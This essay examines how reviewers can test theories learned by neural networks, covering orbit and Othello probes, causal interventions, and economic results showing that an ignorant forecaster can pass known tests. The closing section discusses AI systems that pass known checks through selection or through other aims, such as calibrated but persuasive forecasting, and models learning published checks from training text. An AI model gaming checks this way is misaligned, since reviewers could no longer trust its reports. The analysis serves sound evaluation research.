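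A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so two planets of different mass can follow the same path while the sun pulls on them with different forces. This test might therefore seem unfair, because the force can't be worked out from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two known forces from each test system, which leaves only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

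An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. A transformer trained on 20 million games almost always predicted a legal move. Vafa and colleagues then gave each board position a random label, fine-tuned the network on some examples and tested it on others. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for giving the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. It seems to have learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all its training required.

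A poor result on the probe does not prove that a system lacks the theory. In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues showed three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, orbits with a few force values and asked for the rest. Most answers were poor, although these models could certainly state Newton's law. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have failed to recognize that the law applied. The probe also tests only the theory the researcher names, so a low score doesn't identify which theory the system uses instead.

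### Changing the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *From Kepler to Newton*, a follow-up at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and traced part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It only partly learned this. The best match between its internal representation of the bins and their true positions had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud.

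Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and they added noise to the earlier positions during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's laws need only two, because to a good approximation

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

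and gravity determines the acceleration from the current position. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out something equivalent to the force. A network that sees 100 can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done.

To see which method the networks used, Liu and colleagues tested how accurately a linear formula could read various quantities from their internal activity:

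| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that fits ellipses.

The two studies are compatible because they used different tests. Reading the force from a network's activity shows that the information is there, but not that the network would use it in a new task, which the inductive bias probe measures. The follow-up's problem was also easier because its sun always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass tenfold. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star, so a network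 limited to two positions could not have solved their version.

### When a false theory is good enough

Often only the accuracy of the predictions matters. A harbourmaster can forecast tides by fitting a sum of regular waves to past measurements, without any theory of how water moves. If the forecasts give the depth to within ten centimetres and ships need no more accuracy than that, a truer theory would not make the ships safer. Gelman judges statistical models in much the same way.

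The philosopher Bas van Fraassen extends this view to science as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he holds that science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable events is true. Believing more adds risk, and he argues that we can get the full benefit of a theory without doing so.

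Whether a theory is adequate depends on the conditions of use and how much error the user can accept. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, the line y = x can replace the sine for angles up to about 0.39 radians, and it is simpler. Within such limits, a holdout check on data from the same conditions is the right test, and the user does not need to know whether the theory is true. By that standard, Vafa and colleagues' transformer is a good tool for predicting orbits in solar systems like those it was trained on.

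Accuracy in one set of conditions does not guarantee accuracy in another. Dredging the harbour's channel, for example, may change the tides in ways that cannot be predicted from the old measurements. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a network from different random starting points. Each copy began with a mass on a spring, then had to account for a pendulum, a planet and other systems as well, using one theory for all of them. Some copies fitted the spring well but failed when the pendulum was added, and others got as far as the planet before failing. Their earlier success had depended on features of the systems they had already seen.

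The surviving theories also became more alike. On the simplest systems, over 90% of the copies learned something close to a Hamiltonian, a formula that adds kinetic and potential energy. With more systems, most shifted towards a Lagrangian, which subtracts potential energy from kinetic energy. Physicists regard these as two ways of writing the same mechanics, and Fu and colleagues note that the Lagrangian suits the coordinates of the data they supplied. The shift is therefore weak evidence about nature. The failures show more clearly how varied conditions expose a wrong theory.

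### Interventions and explanations

A theory may also be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. The encyclopedia gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, or aggressive children may seek out the games. Suppose that half of all children play such games, half are aggressive, and 90% either do both or do neither. Both theories can fit these figures exactly, so observing more children would never show which is right. But if researchers took the games away from randomly chosen children, the first theory predicts that 10% of them would be aggressive, and the second predicts 50%. With about seven children, the two predictions would differ by two standard errors.

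Under strong conditions, good decisions show that a system has an accurate causal model of its surroundings. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision after learning that someone has intervened on its surroundings. They prove that if its decisions are optimal for a large enough set of interventions, an observer can reconstruct the causal model from the decisions alone. The observer mixes interventions in different proportions and notes where the agent changes its decision. At that point both options must be equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. If the decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

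This result is encouraging for a reviewer who can't look inside a system, but it requires a very large set of interventions, covering every variable that affects the outcome, including ones the agent can't see. A reviewer who has tested only a few interventions can't draw the same conclusion. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change those variables, so it doesn't apply to many practical decisions.

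Accurate predictions are rarely enough when the purpose is explanation. AUTO-PSYCH was supposed to find out how people judge randomness, so it matters whether people compare sequences with a prototype or reason about causes, even if both theories predict nearly the same answers. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that a theory may fit better than human-written theories, and even be shorter, without giving psychologists a satisfying explanation.

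People value explanations that extend to new cases. When Uranus departed from its predicted path, astronomers used Newton's theory to work out where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. An ellipse fitted to Uranus's orbit would not have told them where to look. But when they explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, they predicted a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist. Newton's theory was not exactly right, even though it had passed a severe test with Neptune, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

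### Settling a given case

The reviewer should first ask what someone will use the theory for. If they need only predictions in familiar conditions, new data from those conditions are enough to test it. If they need more than that, the reviewer has to find rival theories, fit them all to the same data and look for a feasible experiment on which the fitted theories disagree. Expected information gain is a good way to choose among experiments, provided it is calculated from the fitted theories. Each theory's predictions should be on record before anyone collects the new data.

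For judgements of randomness, the obvious next step is to test all the winning theories together on pairs for which their predictions differ. An intervention might reveal more. According to the Bayesian theory, people compare a fair coin with some more regular process, so telling them what that process is should change their answers. The prototype theories give no reason to expect a change.

For orbits, a reviewer could give the simulated planet a sudden push. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would combine positions from before and after the push, so its predictions should be wrong for some time. A network that relies on the last two positions should recover almost at once. The reviewer could tell the two networks apart from their predictions alone. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, and the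 push would test this. Even that network would probably fail if the sun's mass changed, because the mass was constant during training.

An experiment that refutes one theory does not prove its rival. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Foucault's nineteenth-century experiment favoured the wave theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem objected that the result counted against the particle theory and its other assumptions taken together, not against the particle theory alone, and that light might be neither particles nor waves. The reviewer should also run a predictive check on the winning theory, since all the theories being compared may be wrong.

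No observation can settle some disagreements between theories. Newton's mechanics, for example, makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin point out that other theories may seem equivalent only until someone invents a better instrument or revises a background assumption. Until then, a reviewer can accept the predictions the theories share and leave the choice between them open.

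## Whether a theorist who knows nothing can pass every test

A theorist might know nothing about the subject and want only to pass the test, though people who compare theories usually assume that each theorist was trying to describe the data. Economists have studied whether a test can distinguish such a theorist from a real expert. They found that an ignorant theorist who knows the test can nearly always pass it by choosing a theory at random in the right way, unless the reviewer has some further advantage.

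### One coin flip

Suppose a theorist announces a probability p of heads before a reviewer sees a single coin flip. The reviewer accepts the theory if the coin lands heads and p is at least 1/2, or if it lands tails and p is below 1/2.

An expert who knows the true probability passes at least half the time. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the expert announces 0.9 and passes 90% of the time. If the coin is fair, the expert announces 0.5 and passes half the time.

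Someone who knows nothing can announce 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Whichever way the coin lands, exactly one of these announcements passes, so this person also passes half the time. An expert on a heavily biased coin passes more often, but the reviewer can't require a higher pass rate without failing experts whose coins are fair.

### Forecasting rain without knowing the weather

Weather forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. (This differs from a calibrated check, which has uniform p-values.) A much easier test requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a simple way to pass it. The forecaster starts with 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than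 the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more.

On the twenty yes/no outcomes used throughout, these forecasts average 0.375, and the share of ones is 0.35. But the forecaster assigned zero probability to what happened at each of the three switches, so any test based on the likelihood would reject the theory.

Full calibration is harder to fake. If the forecasts follow a fixed rule, it could rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated whatever the weather does. Lecture slides by Pomatto, *Calibration and Approachability*, give a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. Here the test requires rain on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days, in the long run. The forecaster follows three rules:

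1. If the 75% days have had enough rain so far, announce 75%.
2. Otherwise, if the 25% days have been dry enough, announce 25%.
3. If both records are off, choose at random, favouring the forecast with the better record.

Suppose the forecaster has announced 75% on twelve days and it rained on four of them, two fewer than half. On eight other days the forecaster announced 25% and it rained on five, one more than half. The errors are 2 and 1, so the forecaster now announces 25% with probability 2/3. Rain after a 25% forecast increases that forecast's error, while rain after a 75% forecast reduces it, and a dry day does the reverse. With these odds, the two effects cancel on average when each is weighted by the size of the existing error. Pomatto's proof implies that after T days the typical combined error is at most 1/(2√T) of all days, or half a percentage point after 10,000 days.

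Calibration therefore says little about whether a forecaster knows anything. The Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, says more. It is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, called refinement, which is small when the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
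|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% before dry days, 100% before rainy ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% before dry days, 90% before rainy ones | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, identify expertise with refinement. But a reviewer can't set a passing Brier score without knowing how predictable the weather is, since even the best forecast of a fair coin has an expected score of 0.25. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, conclude that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone.

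### The general result

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to a wide class of tests. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, then removed the remaining restrictions on the test. Suppose a test accepts the true theory with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the truth is. Then for any fixed number of periods and any δ > 0, an ignorant theorist can randomize the choice of theory so that the theory passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever the data are.

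The proof treats the test as a game between the theorist and an imaginary opponent, whom game theorists call Nature:

1. Nature picks the outcomes and the theorist picks a theory. The theorist wins if the theory passes. Both may randomize.
2. Suppose the theorist learns Nature's strategy, including its odds, before choosing. A random choice among sequences gives every sequence a probability, so it is itself a theory. The theorist announces it. It is true, so it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
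3. By the minimax theorem, the theorist can do almost as well without learning Nature's strategy. The theorem needs the chance of passing to vary smoothly with Nature's strategy, which a fixed number of periods guarantees.
4. The theorist therefore has one random strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence.

A predictive check with a 5% false-alarm rate has an ε of 0.05, so an ignorant theorist who knows the statistic can pass almost 95% of the time. Sometimes the theorist doesn't need to randomize. Suppose the statistic is the number of switches in twenty outcomes, and the reviewer rejects a theory if the count falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the theory's predictive distribution. A theory that makes every count from 0 to 19 equally likely can't fail, because even the most extreme counts each have a 5% probability. The sticky hypothesis makes this prediction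 before anyone fits it to data.

The proof shows that a strategy exists but does not construct one. With eleven possible forecasts a day, the number of fixed rules for forecasting twenty days has over a million digits, and the theorist has to assign a probability to each rule. A strategy for a particular test can be much easier to find. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, considers a reviewer who accepts a theory if it gives the observed sequence a higher probability than some benchmark theory does. For twenty outcomes, the ignorant theorist picks one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences at random and announces the benchmark with that sequence ruled out. This makes every other sequence slightly more probable than it is under the benchmark, so the theorist fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, which has a chance of less than one in a million.

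The reviewer could demand a probability of, say, 20 times the benchmark's. But this test would reject the benchmark even if it were true, so the theorem would no longer apply.

### Restricting the theories

The stricter test is useful if the reviewer can rule out theories close to the benchmark. Suppose the reviewer knows that in each period the chance of a yes is either 10% or 90%, but not which. The benchmark is a fair coin, and a theory passes if it assigns the 30 observed outcomes at least 20 times the probability that the coin does. Someone who knows the true theory passes 97% of the time.

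An ignorant theorist can't guarantee a chance of passing above 5%. The sequences on which a given theory passes have a total probability of at most 1 under that theory, so their total probability under the fair coin is at most 1/20. The average of all the permitted theories is the fair coin, so whatever random strategy the theorist uses, they pass no more than 5% of the time under at least one permitted theory.

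The impossibility proof fails here at its second step because the set of permitted theories is not convex, meaning that it doesn't contain every mixture of its members. The fair coin is a mixture of permitted theories but isn't permitted itself. If Nature mixes permitted theories to produce a fair coin, the theorist can't announce that mixture. Olszewski and Sandroni build a similar test that excludes only theories whose forecasts stay close to 50% too much of the time.

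Pomatto proves that a reviewer can test a set of theories if and only if some weighted average of them gives predictions almost as different as possible from every theory in the set. Whether the set is convex doesn't determine this. Suppose the only restriction is that the chance of a yes in the first period is below 25% or above 75%. This set isn't convex, but a reviewer can't test it, because no weighted average of its theories differs enough from all of them. Some convex sets are testable, and so are Markov processes, in which each outcome depends only on the one before. For a given amount of data and false-alarm rate, the test that is hardest for an ignorant theorist to pass compares the theory's likelihood with that of a Bayesian who is uncertain which permitted theory is true.

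For independent yes/no outcomes, Pomatto's results imply that whether a reviewer can test a theory depends on how the theorist states θ. The theory is testable if the theorist must give θ's exact value. If the theorist may instead give a distribution for θ, as Bayesians do, the permitted theories form a convex set, and the impossibility theorem applies. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for this larger set that an ignorant theorist can't be sure of passing, but it gives no probability that such a theorist will fail.

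Any restriction on which theories are allowed risks failing an expert who has the true theory, because the reviewer may wrongly rule that theory out before anyone looks at the data.

### Unlimited data

The reviewer can do better if the test has no deadline. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that rejects the truth with probability zero and that no random strategy passes on every sequence. Pomatto's slides contain a simpler example. For each theory, the reviewer finds a number n such that the theory gives less than a 5% chance that the first n swans are white and a later one is black. The reviewer rejects the theory if this happens, so the true theory fails less than 5% of the time.

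If the theory is that each swan is equally likely to be white or black, n is 5, because five white swans in a row have a probability of 1/32. An ignorant theorist who chooses at random among several theories is certain to fail if the run of white swans exceeds the largest n and a black one then appears. But that can take a very long time, because n is just over 950,000 for a theory in which the first black swan is equally likely to be any of the first million swans.

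Olszewski and Sandroni also prove a less encouraging result. Suppose the reviewer has beliefs about how likely each sequence of data is, and an ignorant theorist knows those beliefs. The theorist can then find a strategy that is likely to pass the test on every sequence outside some set, and can make the reviewer's probability for that set as small as desired. So the reviewer could in principle catch the theorist, but would not expect to.

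To calculate n, the reviewer also needs the theory's predictions about swans nobody has seen yet, which a theorist who gives only one forecast at a time doesn't provide. Olszewski and Sandroni prove in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that a test based only on the outcomes and forecasts so far can't exclude ignorant theorists, even with unlimited data. This is another reason for a reviewer to ask for whole simulated data sets, which also show what a theory implies about sequences that never occurred. Over a fixed number of periods, though, the impossibility theorem also covers tests that use such predictions.

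### Hidden tests, hard computations and rivals

The ignorant theorist's strategy depends on knowing the test, or at least the odds with which the reviewer will choose it. Suppose the data are two coin flips, and there is one test for each of the four possible results. Each test rejects a theory only if its own result occurs and the theory gave that result less than a 5/8 chance. A theorist who knows which test is coming always passes by giving its result a probability of at least 5/8. But no theory can give 5/8 to more than one result, so however the theorist randomizes among theories, there is a test they pass at most a quarter of the time when that test's result occurs. A reviewer who commits to statistics in advance can't choose them to suit the data, but must also keep them secret from the theorist.

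Limits on computing can also help expose an ignorant theorist. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that treats the outcomes as a large number followed by a list of its factors. A theorist fails if a correct list appears and they hadn't given it a high probability. The reviewer can check a list by multiplying, but the ignorant theorist would have to factor the number, which Foster and Vohra think probably can't be done quickly. They recommend scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Most neural networks are far more complicated than the checks reviewers run on them.

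A reviewer with two theorists can compare the probability each assigned to the data. If one of them knows the truth, there is at most a 5% chance that the other's probability is at least 20 times higher. The survey cites a test of this kind by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. According to the survey, if neither theorist knows the truth, both can still produce false forecasts that pass.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies tests that compare decisions instead of forecasts. A reviewer judges a decision-maker against a rival adviser but sees only the results of the decisions actually taken. If the decision-maker and adviser choose at the same time, a scoring rule can identify the better informed. But a decision-maker who wants to win may then choose badly. With two options, no such rule can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions,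 and choosing at random already achieves half.

### Experts who can learn more

Olszewski and Sandroni concluded from a model with penalties for failure that requiring falsifiable theories does not keep out theorists who know nothing. For example, suppose a theorist is paid to name which of two outcomes will not happen, and pays a penalty of 600 if that outcome happens. An expert who knows that the two are equally likely will be wrong half the time, so the payment has to be at least 300 to attract this expert. For a payment of 300, someone who knows nothing can choose at random and break even on average.

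Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, reply that real experts can usually find out more. In their example, the payment is 250, and an expert can spend 50 on a signal that is right three-quarters of the time. An expert who considers both outcomes equally likely buys the signal, pays the penalty a quarter of the time, and earns 250 − 150 − 50 = 50 on average. An expert who already considers one outcome at least twice as likely as the other earns at least 50 on average without the signal. The ignorant theorist declines because he would lose 50 on average.

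This is a more realistic picture of science, in which experts hold incomplete beliefs and improve them. The result depends on two assumptions, that ignorant theorists cannot acquire the signal and that they judge a strategy by its worst case. If they instead act on hunches that the reviewer doesn't know, no contract can both attract every expert and deter every ignorant theorist.

### Systems selected for passing

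An AI system can end up in the ignorant theorist's position without intending to deceive anyone. If a developer builds many systems and keeps whichever ones pass a known check, the selection has the same effect as the theorist's strategy. By contrast, a system trained only to fit data is rewarded for giving high probabilities to what happened, whether or not it would pass the check. Scientist AI's training is based on the same idea.

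Li and Huggins's single split check on the average of normal data, with a 5% threshold, shows how far apart the two can be. One theory is correct, and the other assumes twice the true standard deviation:

| | Correct theory | Theory with twice the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one check | 95% | 99.99% |
| Passes 50 independent checks in a row | 8% | 99.6% |
| Typical probability given to 50 observations, relative to the correct theory | 1 | 1 in 8 million |

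A developer who rejects every system that fails a check would usually discard the correct theory and keep the wrong one. Training on fit strongly favours the correct theory. In this example, the reviewer could avoid this by comparing the two theories' scores on new data instead of counting passes.

The theorem doesn't establish how often selection produces such a system. It guarantees a strategy that works on every possible sequence, and Olszewski and Sandroni note that a theorist who wants to delay rejection for a very long time must choose the odds very precisely. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to find that strategy. But a developer only needs one that works on the kind of data the reviewer uses, and the overly wide theory shows that such a strategy can be easy to find.

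Fund managers are a human example of selection on a known measure. Investors often judge them by the Sharpe ratio, which compares average returns with how much they vary. Foster and Vohra explain in their survey that managers can use derivatives to hide the risk of a rare but large loss and look good for long periods. A fund that collects premiums every year and has a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 90% chance of a flawless ten-year record.

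A system that knows the truth but has other aims can also pass a known check. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who wants to influence a decision-maker while passing a calibration test. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the rest, and the decision-maker carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50%. An expert who sells umbrellas can forecast 50% every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the decision-maker carries an umbrella twice as often as with honest forecasts.

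A reviewer who sees only predictions and outcomes may not be able to tell whether the developer chose a system because it passed the check. The developer's records of which systems it discarded, and why, would help. A standard check is harder to keep secret, since language models may learn about published checks from their training text.
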